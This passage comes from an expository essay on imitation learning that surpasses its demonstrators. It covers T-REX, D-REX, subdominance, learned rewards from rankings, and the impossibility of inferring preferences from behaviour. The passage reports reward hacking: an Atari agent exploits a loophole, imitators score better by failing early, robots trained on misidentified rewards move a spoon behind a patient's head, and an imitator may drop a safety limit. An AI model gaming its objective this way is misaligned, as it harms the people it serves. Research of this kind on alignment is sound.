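|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 6 | 4 | – | 6 + 36 = 42 |
| Imitator A | 4 | 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 4 + 18 = 22 |
| Imitator B | 1 | 5 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 1 + 45 = 46 |
| Imitator C | 5.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 5.5 + 31.5 = 37 |

Imitator B lands much closer to the pad and would win easily if distance and spin counted equally, but this novice would reject it. Imitator C is acceptable under any weights but still has a subdominance of 1 because it wins by less than the margin. The margin is meant to make success more likely on demonstrations outside the training data.

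With many demonstrations, the designer averages the subdominance over all of them. Any demonstration that the imitator already beats by the full margin contributes nothing, so careless demonstrations stop affecting the training and the best ones guide it. Under some technical assumptions, Shah and colleagues also prove that the share of demonstrations that still contribute can be used to predict how often the imitator will fall short. If the imitator fails to beat 20 out of 100 demonstrations by the full margin on at least one cost, it should satisfy the person about 80% of the time on new cases.

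They tested the method on five simulated tasks, each with 100 demonstrations from a mediocre program. A method's score was how often its imitator beat a demonstration on every listed cost, divided by how often one demonstration beat another. Their main version scored between 1.03 and 2.64 on all five tasks. Behavioural cloning scored 8.73 on one task but at most 0.19 on the rest. A method that trains the imitator to be indistinguishable from the demonstrator scored higher than theirs on two tasks and zero on two others.

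The researchers then recorded non-experts using game controllers to make simulated lunar landings. These players averaged 173 points, the main version of the method 193, and a clone −75. The other four versions of the method averaged between −487 and 6.

Meeting the listed standards did not always go with doing the task well. On the lander task with computer-generated demonstrations, a version that learned its own costs had the highest acceptability score, 2.24, but its average game score was −269, compared with 113 for the demonstrations. Conversely, an imitator trained on ranked demonstrations, a method the next section explains, balanced a pole on a cart almost perfectly but moved the cart much more than the demonstrators had.

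An example in the appendix shows how an imitator can achieve a lower cost by failing. Each step adds 10 to the cost until the task succeeds. The demonstrator succeeds after four steps, at a cost of 40. One imitator succeeds after six steps, at a cost of 60, while another fails after three, at a cost of 30. The one that fails scores better under subdominance. To correct this, the researchers add extra costs to attempts that end early, since any demonstrator would take for granted that the task should be completed.

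### Demonstrators held back by their controls

Sometimes the demonstrator has the skill but can't show it. In *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) study people who steer a robot arm with a joystick that moves it along one axis at a time. The arm can move along all its axes at once, but the people's demonstrations are slow and jerky, and so is a model trained to imitate them.

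The researchers let the robot experiment and reward it for raising its proximity to the goal. A situation that came n steps before the end of a demonstration gets a proximity of δⁿ, where δ is between 0 and 1. An earlier method pushed proximity towards zero in situations that the demonstrator never reached, which discouraged shortcuts. Li and colleagues instead fill in the proximity of such a situation whenever it lies on a path between two situations with reliable estimates.

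Suppose a demonstrator who can't move diagonally crosses a six-by-six grid from corner to corner in ten steps. A robot that can move diagonally needs only five. If δ is 0.9, the starting corner has a proximity of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 and the goal has 1. The method lowers the exponent by two with each diagonal step, so proximity rises through 0.43, 0.53, 0.66 and 0.81, and every step of the shortcut earns a reward.

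A real robot arm took 100 seconds to pick up and place an object with the clone and 12 seconds with the new method. In a simulated maze, the demonstrator could use only a tenth of the robot's acceleration. The new method reached the goal every time, while the clone reached it 12% of the time, and every action the new method took exceeded the demonstrator's limit. Exceeding the limit is fine if it came from a bad joystick. But according to the paper, people also restrict robots during demonstrations for safety, and an imitator that removes a safety limit may no longer be pursuing the same goal.

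Operators also set the pace, and they are often slow because remote control is awkward. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how fast quicker demonstrators would move along a given path. They then kept the path of each demonstration and replaced its timing. A robot trained on cup-stacking demonstrations retimed to the pace of the fastest quarter stacked the cups in 3.50 seconds instead of 6.02 and succeeded in 29 of 30 trials. A robot trained only on the fastest quarter succeeded in 9 of 30, so the slow demonstrations contained useful information about how to stack cups.

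Other methods get similar gains. *DemoSpeedup* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) made robots up to three times faster by speeding up the parts of a task that seem to need the least precision, and some of the faster robots also succeeded more often. *SAIL* (2025) reports speeds up to 3.2 times those of the demonstrations on real robots, and *SpeedTuning* (2026) reports speedups of over 2.4 times from rewarding speed directly. According to *EgoSpeedUp* (2026), existing methods lack an outside reference for how fast a task should be done. Moon and colleagues take their reference speed from other people, which is some evidence that the pace is reasonable. Their retiming also removes every recorded pause, which helps if the operator was hesitating but not if they were waiting for glue to set.

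Demonstrators also fumble and try again. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses these retries to judge which actions helped. Annotators mark the moment when a correction begins, and a model learns that the situation was getting worse before that moment and better afterwards. The researchers then clone the demonstrations, weighting each short stretch of movement from 0 to 1 by how much it improved the situation. On held-out recordings, actions that annotators had labelled as bad received an average weight of 0.11. Across four tasks with 20 trials each, the robot succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 41% for an ordinary clone. On the drawer-opening task, the success rates were 60% and 10%.

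This method relies less on the designer's idea of a mistake than the others do, because the person's own correction shows where the mistake happened. The researchers acknowledge that some retries are exploratory and don't follow a slip. Someone who puts a cup down and picks it up again may just be finding out how heavy it is.

### What the list leaves out

Greater skill seems to be the least controversial improvement an imitator can make, provided it does at least as well as the person on everything the person cares about. But the guarantees cover only the features the designer listed, and only if the designer was right about whether more or less of each is better.

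Suppose a driver takes a passenger across town in 30 minutes, uses 3 litres of fuel and brakes hard twice. An imitator takes 24 minutes, uses 2.8 litres and brakes hard nine times. If we compare only time and fuel, the imitator does better however the two are weighted. But if the passenger counts a litre of fuel as one extra minute and each hard stop as two, the driver's trip comes to 30 + 3 + 4 = 37 minutes and the imitator's to 24 + 2.8 + 18 = 44.8, so the passenger was better off with the driver.

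Adding hard braking to the list would have exposed the problem. But longer lists are harder to satisfy. If an imitator has an independent 90% chance of matching the person on each feature, it matches every feature on a two-item list 81% of the time, but on a ten-item list only 35% of the time. A designer who wants to report an improvement therefore has a reason to keep the list short.

Discomfort can also depend on combinations of features. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), passengers continuously rated their comfort in a car that drove either calmly or dynamically, with or without a pedestrian. The pedestrian caused the most severe discomfort when the car drove dynamically, but made no difference to the lowest comfort ratings when it drove calmly. A weighted sum with one term for driving style and another for pedestrians can't represent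 this, because it gives the pedestrian the same effect in both cases. The designer would need to add a feature for the combination.

Learning from a person's behavior can get even the direction of a preference wrong. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had 15 students drive in a simulator and later ride as passengers in four styles: their own (disguised), an aggressive style, a defensive style and another student's. On average they preferred to be driven more defensively than they drove, for example with longer gaps to the car in front. A designer who concluded from their driving that short gaps are good would have the preference backwards for many of them as passengers.

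The students could not easily have corrected the designer. On each task, 80 to 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, but 46 to 67% could not tell which style was their own. The study was small, its simulator didn't move, and the preference for defensive driving was statistically clear on only two of four tasks. A later simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), also found that only some people prefer a style like their own. Most participants preferred a passive style that adapted to oncoming traffic.

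The officer's work raises the same problem. *Superhuman Fairness* (Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart, 2023) applies subdominance to decisions about people. It calls a system γ-superhuman if, with probability at least γ, the system does at least as well as human decision-makers on every listed measure of error and unfairness. The designer then doesn't have to decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness. One of the measures is the gap between the rates at which two groups receive a favourable decision. If the officer funds half the applications from her own town and 30% of the rest, the gap is 20 percentage points, and an imitator that narrows it counts as better on that measure. But she wants some of that gap, so the imitator could beat her on every measure by overriding her loyalty to her town. A later section looks at how designers choose such measures.

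Doing at least as well on every listed feature is therefore a good test only when the list is complete and correctly records whether more of each feature is better or worse. The test can also be too strict. Saving the officer's money until autumn raises her return but makes some groups wait, so it fails the test if delay is on the list, even though she might gladly accept it.

The hardest cases are those where the person is slow on purpose. Suppose the officer telephones every group she refuses and spends twenty minutes explaining why. She may do this because she thinks a refused group deserves a conversation. An imitator could send each group a clear and accurate letter in a second, which would count as a huge improvement if the list treats less time as better. A designer who isn't sure why she calls can list the time spent on refusals with both signs, so that any change to it counts as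 a possible loss. The imitator should then add up the budgets and leave the phone calls to her.

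## Learning from rankings what better would look like

The guarantees in the last section depend on a designer who knows which features make an attempt better or worse. A person can supply that information without listing the features, by ranking several attempts from worst to best. Someone who can't land a simulated spacecraft smoothly can still tell which of two landings was smoother. If the higher-ranked landings are smoother, a model can learn that smoothness is better and then land more smoothly than anyone in the recordings did.

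A ranking records what a person approves of, which can differ from what the person manages to do. Rankings are therefore useful for training a model to do better than someone whose attempts are all poor.

### From a ranking to a reward function

Brown and colleagues turned this idea into a method called T-REX in 2019. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning fits a reward function that makes the demonstrations look near-optimal. T-REX instead fits one that gives each demonstration a higher return than those ranked below it, so all of them can be bad. The ranking also rules out a reward function that gives zero to everything, because it would give every demonstration the same return.

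The designer starts with about a dozen recordings ranked by quality. The recordings only have to show the situations, since the method doesn't use the demonstrator's actions. Twelve recordings make 66 pairs, too few to train a neural network well, so the program cuts them into short segments. It picks two recordings at random, takes a segment from each, and labels the one from the higher-ranked recording as better. For simulated robots, the researchers used 5,000 pairs of segments, each 50 steps long. Some labels are wrong because a poor attempt can contain a good stretch, but the researchers accepted these errors to get more training examples.

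The network gives a reward to every situation in a segment and adds these up to get the segment's predicted return, R. It then predicts which of two segments, i and j, is the better one:

P(j is better) = e^Rⱼ / (e^Rᵢ + e^Rⱼ)

This is the noisy-rationality formula applied to whole stretches of behaviour, so predicted returns of 2 for segment j and 1 for segment i give j a probability of .73, the same as in the earlier example of the two grants. The loss for the pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the segment that the ranking puts higher. That loss is 0.31 if the higher segment is j and 1.31 if it is i. In the second case, training raises the predicted return of i and lowers that of j.

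The last step is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and repeats those that lead to higher returns. The program practises the task using the network's rewards, with nobody supervising. Because it can try actions that no recording contains, it can do better than the best recorded attempt.

The designer still makes some assumptions. In most of the video games the researchers tested, the segment from the better recording never started earlier than the segment from the worse one. This favours reward functions that rise as the game goes on. In the robot tasks, the researchers added a standard penalty for using a lot of force.

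### Where T-REX beat its demonstrators

The robot tasks were to make each of three simulated bodies move forward as fast as possible. The demonstrations came from a program that was still learning, and the researchers ranked them by their true returns.

For a two-legged body called HalfCheetah, the best of nine poor attempts covered a distance of 12.5, and the imitator covered 46.9. It crawled like the demonstrator, but faster. Given better attempts, the best of which covered 89.9, the imitator covered 143.4 with a nearly optimal gait. A program trained on the true reward covered 199. The one-legged Hopper also improved at every level of demonstration, but the four-legged Ant did not. When Ant's best demonstration covered 54.6, the imitator covered only 7.3, and the researchers found that the learned reward matched the true one less closely for this body.

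They also tested eight Atari video games, hiding the score from the network. In a separate test, they replaced the correct ranking with judgments from online workers. Six workers watched each pair of recordings and chose the better performance, and the most common answer became the label.

| Game | Best attempt | T-REX with correct ranking | Pairs the workers got right | T-REX with workers' ranking |
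|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

With the correct ranking, T-REX beat the best attempt in seven of the eight games, and in four of them it more than doubled the score. These figures are the best of three training runs. With the workers' ranking, it beat the best attempt in five games. In a test on Hopper with artificial errors, the method coped with up to about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. But the share of correct pairs doesn't predict success very well, since T-REX did well on Beam Rider with 63% of pairs correct and badly on Pong with 80%.

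A high score also doesn't prove that the network learned what the ranker wanted. In Q\*bert, the predicted rewards tracked the score poorly, and the agent succeeded by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board for points, a trick that no demonstration had shown. In Pong, the network learned to favour long, close games.

When it learned from recordings of human novices, T-REX beat the best novice at Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. It scored 0 at Montezuma's Revenge, against the best novice's 2,600, and 551 at Ms Pacman, against 1,360. According to the researchers, these two games and Hero require finding a way through a maze and balancing several objectives, such as collecting objects while avoiding enemies. A ranking of whole attempts gives little information about how to trade one objective for another.

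The researchers also tried replacing the ranker with an assumption that each of the learning program's attempts was better than the one before. This worked about as well as the correct ranking in most of the robot tasks. Using the same shortcut on the grants officer's ten years of files would mean assuming that her judgement has improved every year. It may have improved as she got to know the county, or it may have worsened if she grew tired of the job.

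### Making worse attempts on purpose

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces another way to do without a ranker. Its method, D-REX, trains a clone on unranked demonstrations, then records the clone acting with different amounts of noise. At noise level ε, the clone takes a random action with probability ε and its usual action otherwise. D-REX ranks the less noisy recordings above the noisier ones and passes the ranking to T-REX. The researchers made 100 ranked recordings from ten demonstrations of an Atari game, 20 at each of five noise levels.

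The method assumes that the clone is much better than a random player and that more noise makes it worse. In a simplified analysis where the clone picks the best of many actions with probability β, the expected share of wrong actions at noise level ε is 1 − β(1 − ε). If β is 0.6, the clone is wrong 40% of the time without noise, 70% of the time when ε is 0.5, and nearly always when ε is 1. In the researchers' tests, performance fell almost steadily as they added noise.

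The reward network learns to reward whatever becomes less common as noise increases. If a car stays on the road in the clean recordings and leaves it in the noisy ones, staying on the road gets a high reward. Anything equally common at all noise levels gets no reward.

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. HalfCheetah's return rose from 188 to 973, and the Atari scores rose by 39% on average, excluding Q\*bert, where the agent exploited a known loophole. The failure was again Pong, where D-REX scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14.

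But noise disrupts the officer's consistent mistakes as well as her skills. Without noise, her clone always refuses the rowing club. If it can only fund or refuse, it will fund the club a quarter of the time when ε is 0.5 and half the time when ε is 1. D-REX ranks these noisier recordings lower, so the network learns that funding the club is bad. D-REX can remove her random errors, but like ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, it treats the effect of her false belief as one of her aims. A human ranker who knew that the club was registered could correct this if at least one recording showed the club getting a grant.

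### How much error the guarantee allows

The D-REX paper also gives a condition under which an imitator is certain to beat the demonstrator's average. It treats the learned reward as a weighted sum of features, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1, and the true reward as the learned reward plus some error. The imitator is certain to win if

J\* − J_D > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

Here J\* is the best possible return and J_D is the demonstrator's average return. The term d is the largest difference, across all features, between the imitator's discounted total and the best policy's, and e is the largest error in the learned reward in any situation.

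The last term covers the worst case, where the learned reward is e too low wherever the best policy goes and e too high wherever the imitator goes. The learned reward then understates the gap between them by 2e at every step. With discounting, the weights on the steps add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ).

At a discount of 0.99, that sum is 100. A reward error of 0.01 per situation then gives 2 × 0.01 × 100 = 2. Even if d is zero, the demonstrator must fall more than 2 units of return short of the optimum before the guarantee applies. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100. When the optimum is 100, the guarantee could cover a demonstrator who collects 90 but not one who collects 99. With an error of 0.1, the required shortfall rises to 20.

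The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an imitator can still do better than its demonstrators when the condition fails. Nobody can check the condition in advance without knowing the true reward, which limits its practical use. The error e is also the worst error in *any* situation, including situations missing from the recordings, and an imitator enters those when it tries to go beyond its demonstrators.

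### How much a comparison rules out

Each comparison eliminates some possible weights. Suppose a person prefers drive B to drive A, and B scores 3 points higher for speed but 1 point lower for comfort. Any weights that count comfort more than three times as much as speed would put A ahead, so the comparison rules them out.

In the D-REX analysis, each random comparison removes half of the remaining wrong candidates, so 1/2ᵏ of them are left after k comparisons. Getting down to 1% takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 comparisons, so seven are enough, leaving 1/128, or about 0.8%. On this reasoning, a person could remove 99% of the wrong candidates in a couple of minutes.

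A random comparison rules out about half of the candidates only if they are badly wrong. Each candidate's weights can be pictured as an arrow. An arrow at right angles to the true one gives the wrong ranking on half of all random comparisons, but an arrow 9 degrees away is wrong on only 5%, so it has a 70% chance of remaining after seven comparisons. With just two features, seven random comparisons leave an average of one candidate in eight.

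Real comparisons aren't random either, and the paper acknowledges that random ones are infeasible in practice. Attempts by the same person tend to vary in the same few ways. If every faster drive in the recordings is also more comfortable by the same amount, every comparison rules out the same weights, so ten thousand comparisons rule out no more than one does. Many comparisons also follow from others. Twelve ranked attempts make 66 pairs, but the 11 comparisons between neighbours imply the other 55.

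### Rewards that fit the ranking and track something else

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed that learning a reward from comparisons can go badly wrong even with a huge number of them. The researchers added noise to an expert program to generate 324 attempts at each of several simulated robot tasks. They used the true reward to compare every pair of attempts, which gave 52,326 correct comparisons per task. They then trained a reward network on these comparisons, checked it on attempts it had not seen, and trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

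| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Robot trained on | Predicted return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | Learned reward | 45 | −43 | 10% |
| | | True reward | 3 | −6 | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | Learned reward | 277 | −27 | 60% |
| | | True reward | 124 | 129 | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | Learned reward | 17 | −47 | 1% |
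| | | True reward | 10 | 248 | 97% |

The learned reward gave its highest scores to the robots that were doing worst. Reinforcement learning had worked as intended, but the reward was wrong.

In the feeding task, almost every attempt brought the spoon towards the patient's mouth from the front. The true reward falls as the spoon gets further from the mouth in any direction, but the network's reward depended on the spoon's signed position, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. At 10 centimetres in front, a reward of minus the distance and a reward of minus the position both give −10. At 10 centimetres behind, the first still gives −10, but the second gives +10, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In the reaching task, good attempts involved slightly faster joints, so the robot folded its arm and spun.

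These results limit what we can conclude from T-REX's successes. Tien and colleagues also tested HalfCheetah and found the learned reward was roughly right once they had enough comparisons. The true reward in that task depends almost entirely on forward speed, and they attribute the result to this simplicity, which few human aims share.

A network's accuracy on new comparisons was a poor guide to how well the robot would perform. When the researchers simulated a user who mislabelled under 3% of pairs, the networks stayed accurate but the robots got much worse. Missing information also hurt performance. In one version of the feeding task, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the network had data on the food. Without those data, it succeeded 4% of the time, because it got the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. If the officer cares about how a group treats its volunteers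 and her files don't mention it, the network will score groups on something else that well-run groups have in common, such as neat budgets.

Tien and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, a penalty for behaviour that strays from the recordings, but the robot got around it and performed even worse.

### Finding out what the ranking left open

T-REX and D-REX each learn a single reward function, while Bayesian REX, introduced in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020), samples many. It first trains a network to summarise each frame of a game as 64 numbers, so that a candidate reward function is a set of 64 weights. The program can then draw 100,000 candidates on a laptop in about five minutes, and those that fit the ranking better appear more often. These candidates give the designer a range of predicted returns for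 any policy, including the low end.

In Beam Rider, a policy that does nothing scores 0 points but survives until the software times out. Its average predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best ordinary policy tested. But its fifth percentile, the level that only one candidate in 20 falls below, was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the ordinary policy. A cautious designer would therefore be right to reject the do-nothing policy.

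In Breakout, where the player knocks out layers of bricks with a ball, comparing policies by their fifth percentile favoured the wrong one. The optimised policy scored 401 points but had a fifth percentile of −370, while a policy that never released the ball had a fifth percentile of 1.0. The ranked attempts had scored 32 at most and had not reached the top layers, so no number of comparisons among them could rule out that only the lower bricks were worth hitting. The researchers then added one recording of each policy, ranking the optimised policy above all the old attempts and the other below them. The fifth percentiles moved to 289 for the optimised policy and −13.5 for the other.

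Later methods choose such questions more deliberately. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, 2024) ask about the attempts whose place in the ranking should reduce the network's uncertainty most. They tested this on small grid worlds. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. Good attempts stop at the goal, so a network can mistake still water for the goal. In one such world, which also contained lava, their method averaged a return of 17.7, compared with 8.7 for the standard approach. The statistical evidence was weak because there were only five runs per task.

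*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) directs the questions at whatever the person taught badly. Suppose someone shows a robot how to carry coffee past a laptop but pays little attention to how close the cup gets to people. The method sorts the features into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant. It keeps what it inferred about the laptop and discards what it inferred about distance from people. It then shows the person two movements that differ mainly in that distance and tells them which feature to look at.

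In simulation, the sorting alone improved results by 13% on average after five questions, and by 30.8% in the best case. In a study with 12 people, the sorting and the explanations each helped. However, the researchers gave the program the correct sorting, so the study didn't test how well a robot can diagnose bad teaching from real people. The explanations also had a drawback. When a simulated person looked only at one poorly taught feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then fell, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the rest. One participant was not "sure how much to prioritize" the feature they had been told to watch.

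The method uses a language model to help identify irrelevant features, and pushes their weights towards zero. This is harmless when the feature is the robot's distance from an apple. But a language model might well label an applicant's town irrelevant, and the program would then start to discount the officer's loyalty before asking her anything.

*Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects more than a ranking. It attaches a short critique to every moment of a recording, describing how far the task has got, whether the action was good and which movement would have been better. The imitator learns to copy an expert's actions and also to act in ways that would earn the expert's critiques. When a robot had to put a lid on a box, this raised the success rate from 55% for an ordinary clone to 80%. Reducing each critique to one number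 gave 64%, while replacing the sentences with fixed categories gave 82%. On this task, the gain therefore came from keeping different kinds of feedback separate, not from putting them into sentences.

The critiques come from rules that the researchers wrote for each task, so they reflect the researchers' idea of a mistake. When OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from 2025, wrote the critiques instead, the success rate was 55%, about the same as with randomly shuffled critiques. The training penalty also disappears once the imitator matches the expert's critiques. The method is therefore a way to reach an expert's level from mixed data, whereas T-REX is meant to do better than the best attempt.

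### How far to go

Suppose a trainee runs four trial rounds of grants that differ only in the share of money going to the officer's own town, which is 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The officer ranks each round above the one before. A reward function equal to the share fits her ranking perfectly. But suppose she thinks a little under half is about right, because the rest of the county needs money too, and her own score is −(share − 45)².

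| Share to her town | Learned reward | Her own score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | −1,225 |
| 20% | 20 | −625 |
| 30% | 30 | −225 |
| 40% | 40 | −25 |
| 100% | 100 | −3,025 |

Both columns are consistent with all six of her comparisons. An imitator that maximises the learned reward gives every pound to her town, which she would consider far worse than the worst round she ranked. The gaps between her scores shrink from 600 to 400 to 200, which suggests that she is close to her limit, but a ranking records only the order of the rounds.

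Her ranking establishes which direction she approves of between 10% and 40%. Anything beyond 40% is a guess about what she would approve of next. The guess is safe in Breakout, because every extra brick is worth points until the bricks run out. It is much riskier for grants, where adding more of one good thing often makes something else worse.

Whoever ranks the rounds also decides which direction counts as better. If the engineer ranked the same four rounds by people reached per pound, the order might be reversed, and T-REX would then steer money away from her town. Her own ranking reflects only what she approves of when she looks at the rounds, and she might want something different after learning more about the other towns.

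An imitator can still go past the best round if it takes small steps and shows her each one. After a round that gives her town 40%, it could draw up one that gives the town 50% and ask her to compare the two. Both are worth −25 under her own score, so she would see no improvement, and the imitator should go no further.

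## Why behaviour alone cannot separate mistakes from preferences

The officer's grant decisions and rankings are both behaviour, and every method so far has needed a premise about how her behaviour relates to what she wants. Collecting more data on her behaviour may not remove that need. In 2015 Christiano described a thought experiment in which the designer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the easy goal inference problem, because real designers have far less to go on, and argued that it was still wide open.

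The table predicts the person perfectly, but it doesn't show which decisions were mistakes. Christiano accepted that a simple model of error is good enough for a narrow task such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally. He doubted that it would work for designing a city or running a company.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) formalises this difficulty as a theorem. Its first premise is that a person's behaviour comes from a reward function, R, and a planner, p. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including all the person's biases, false beliefs and limits. If π is the person's policy, then p(R) = π.

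The designer can observe only π. To set aside the problem of limited data, Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the designer knows π for every situation. Any pair of planner and reward function that produces π then fits the evidence perfectly.

If the planner can be anything, the person's behaviour rules out no reward function. One possible planner outputs π, the person's policy, whatever reward function it receives. Pairing this planner with any reward function therefore reproduces the person's behaviour.

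That planner is implausible, but more plausible explanations can fit the behaviour equally well. Suppose an application from the officer's own town deserves 55 points on its other merits. She adds her usual eight, which brings it to 63, above the threshold of 60. On one account, her reward function includes a preference for local groups, and her planner acts on it correctly. On the other, her reward function gives no weight to the town, and her planner adds eight points whenever she reads a familiar place name. Both accounts predict the same score for every possible application. But an imitator pursuing the first reward function would fund the group, while one pursuing the second would refuse it.

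Inverse reinforcement learning has a milder ambiguity even when the designer knows the planner. Suppose a reward function gives the officer three points for opening a file and subtracts them when she closes it. The points cancel out no matter what she decides, so they never affect her behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that if a person is noisily rational, complete data determine the reward function except for adjustments of this kind. Such adjustments do little harm because they don't change which policy is best in that environment, whereas the two accounts of the home-town bonus recommend different grants.

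Choosing the wrong reward function can lead to very high regret, which is the return an agent loses by not following the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 proof by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy an agent follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

To see why, suppose the best policy under a reward function R earns M, the worst earns m, and the agent's policy earns v. The agent's regret is M − v. If the sign of every reward is reversed, the best policy earns −m and the agent's earns −v, so its regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, the largest regret possible under R, so at least one of them is at least half of that. Choosing the R with the widest gap between M and m gives the result.

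For example, suppose funding a group is worth 1 and refusing it −1, or the other way round, and the designer has no idea which. An imitator that always funds, or always refuses, risks a regret of 2. Tossing a coin guarantees an expected regret of 1, and no policy guarantees less.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. This principle can fail to eliminate the absurd planner. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing, and by that measure some of the most absurd explanations of a person are among the simplest.

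Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three explanations in the table degenerate. The fourth is a sensible explanation of the officer with its sign reversed.

| Explanation of the officer | Reward function | Planner | What an imitator with that reward function does |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has no preferences and her behaviour is fixed | 0 for everything | Outputs her policy whatever the reward | Anything, since all decisions are equally good |
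| She perfectly wants whatever she does | 1 for each decision she would make, 0 for any other | Picks the action with the highest reward | Copies her, including her refusals of the rowing club |
| She perfectly fails at wanting the opposite | −1 for each decision she would make, 0 for any other | Picks the action with the lowest reward | Reverses all her decisions |
| She wants the reverse of what she seems to want | The sensible reward function with its sign reversed | The sensible planner, which first reverses the sign of its input | Funds expensive projects that reach few people, preferably outside her town |

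Each of these explains the eight points she gives local groups. In the first, she gives them by reflex. In the second, she wants to give them, just as she wants to get long budgets wrong. In the third, she wants to decide every local application the other way but never manages to. In the fourth, she dislikes her own town and always acts against that dislike.

The degenerate explanations are simple because each can be built from the officer's policy. Given any explanation of her, a program can work out her policy by running the planner on the reward function. The shortest program for her policy is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation. A few more lines turn that program into a degenerate explanation. For the second one, those lines give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then choose the action with the highest reward. If the shortest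 explanation takes a million characters and all the extra lines take 300, every degenerate explanation takes at most 1,000,300 characters.

The sign-reversed explanation is only two minus signs longer than the sensible one, so simplicity barely helps us tell what she wants from its exact opposite. It also doesn't settle the more realistic question of whether the home-town bonus is a preference or a mistake, because moving the eight points from the reward function to the planner hardly changes the total length.

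In a talk about the theorem, Armstrong observed that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to imply that people are fully rational, so that every decision they make is the best they could have made. A model that imitated a person on this assumption would have no mistakes to correct.

Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that degenerate explanations remain among the simplest even if the measure also counts how long a program takes to run, although for two of the three they must assume that the planner can read the reward function's code. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but a designer could then treat the officer as having no preferences about odd-numbered files and as wanting whatever she does with even-numbered ones. This explanation divides the complexity between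 the planner and the reward function, but is no more sensible than the other three.

### How much the theorem establishes

The proof that any reward function fits any behaviour is complete, but the results about simplicity depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation of the officer is a single character and every other explanation is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by assuming a reasonable one, which can express the few extra lines briefly. They acknowledge that what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open question.

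They also conjecture that a sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible explanation has to specify how large each bias is in every situation and settle questions on which people disagree, such as whether a given habit is a bias at all. They argue that the behaviour does not contain this information.

The sensible explanation may be the simplest one available, even if it is very complex. If people really do pursue goals through flawed planning, the shortest program for the officer's policy may already contain her goals and her flaws. This is a good objection to the conjecture, but the degenerate explanations would still be almost as short, so the choice would depend on a few lines of code whose length varies with the programming language. The sensible explanation and its sign-reversed version would still differ by two minus signs.

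The theorem is also only about behaviour, and other evidence might help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, and Bob has been betting confidently. She stays in, perhaps because she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a lot of money, and his confidence has convinced her that he will. Her action is the same in both cases, but her reasoning is different, so someone who could inspect it might be able to tell which she wants. That person would still need to know which part of her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob's confidence.

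People may still have preferences, and others may still be able to infer them, but the inference needs a normative assumption about what counts as a mistake or a preference, and observation alone cannot supply it. One such assumption is "Reading order is no reason to fund anything." Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that descriptions of how things are cannot establish how they ought to be without a further premise.

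### Asking the officer

The designer cannot settle the question by asking the officer whether she means to favour her town, because her answer is also behaviour. A complete policy includes her answer to every possible question, so the theorem already covers her answers. The officer with no preferences says that she cares about her town because her policy produces those words when someone asks.

To treat her answer as evidence, the designer has to assume some link between what she says and what she wants, for example that she describes her wants correctly when she is calm and has nothing to gain by lying. That assumption is reasonable and often true, but it would fail for the first-read bonus if she sincerely denied that reading order affects her.

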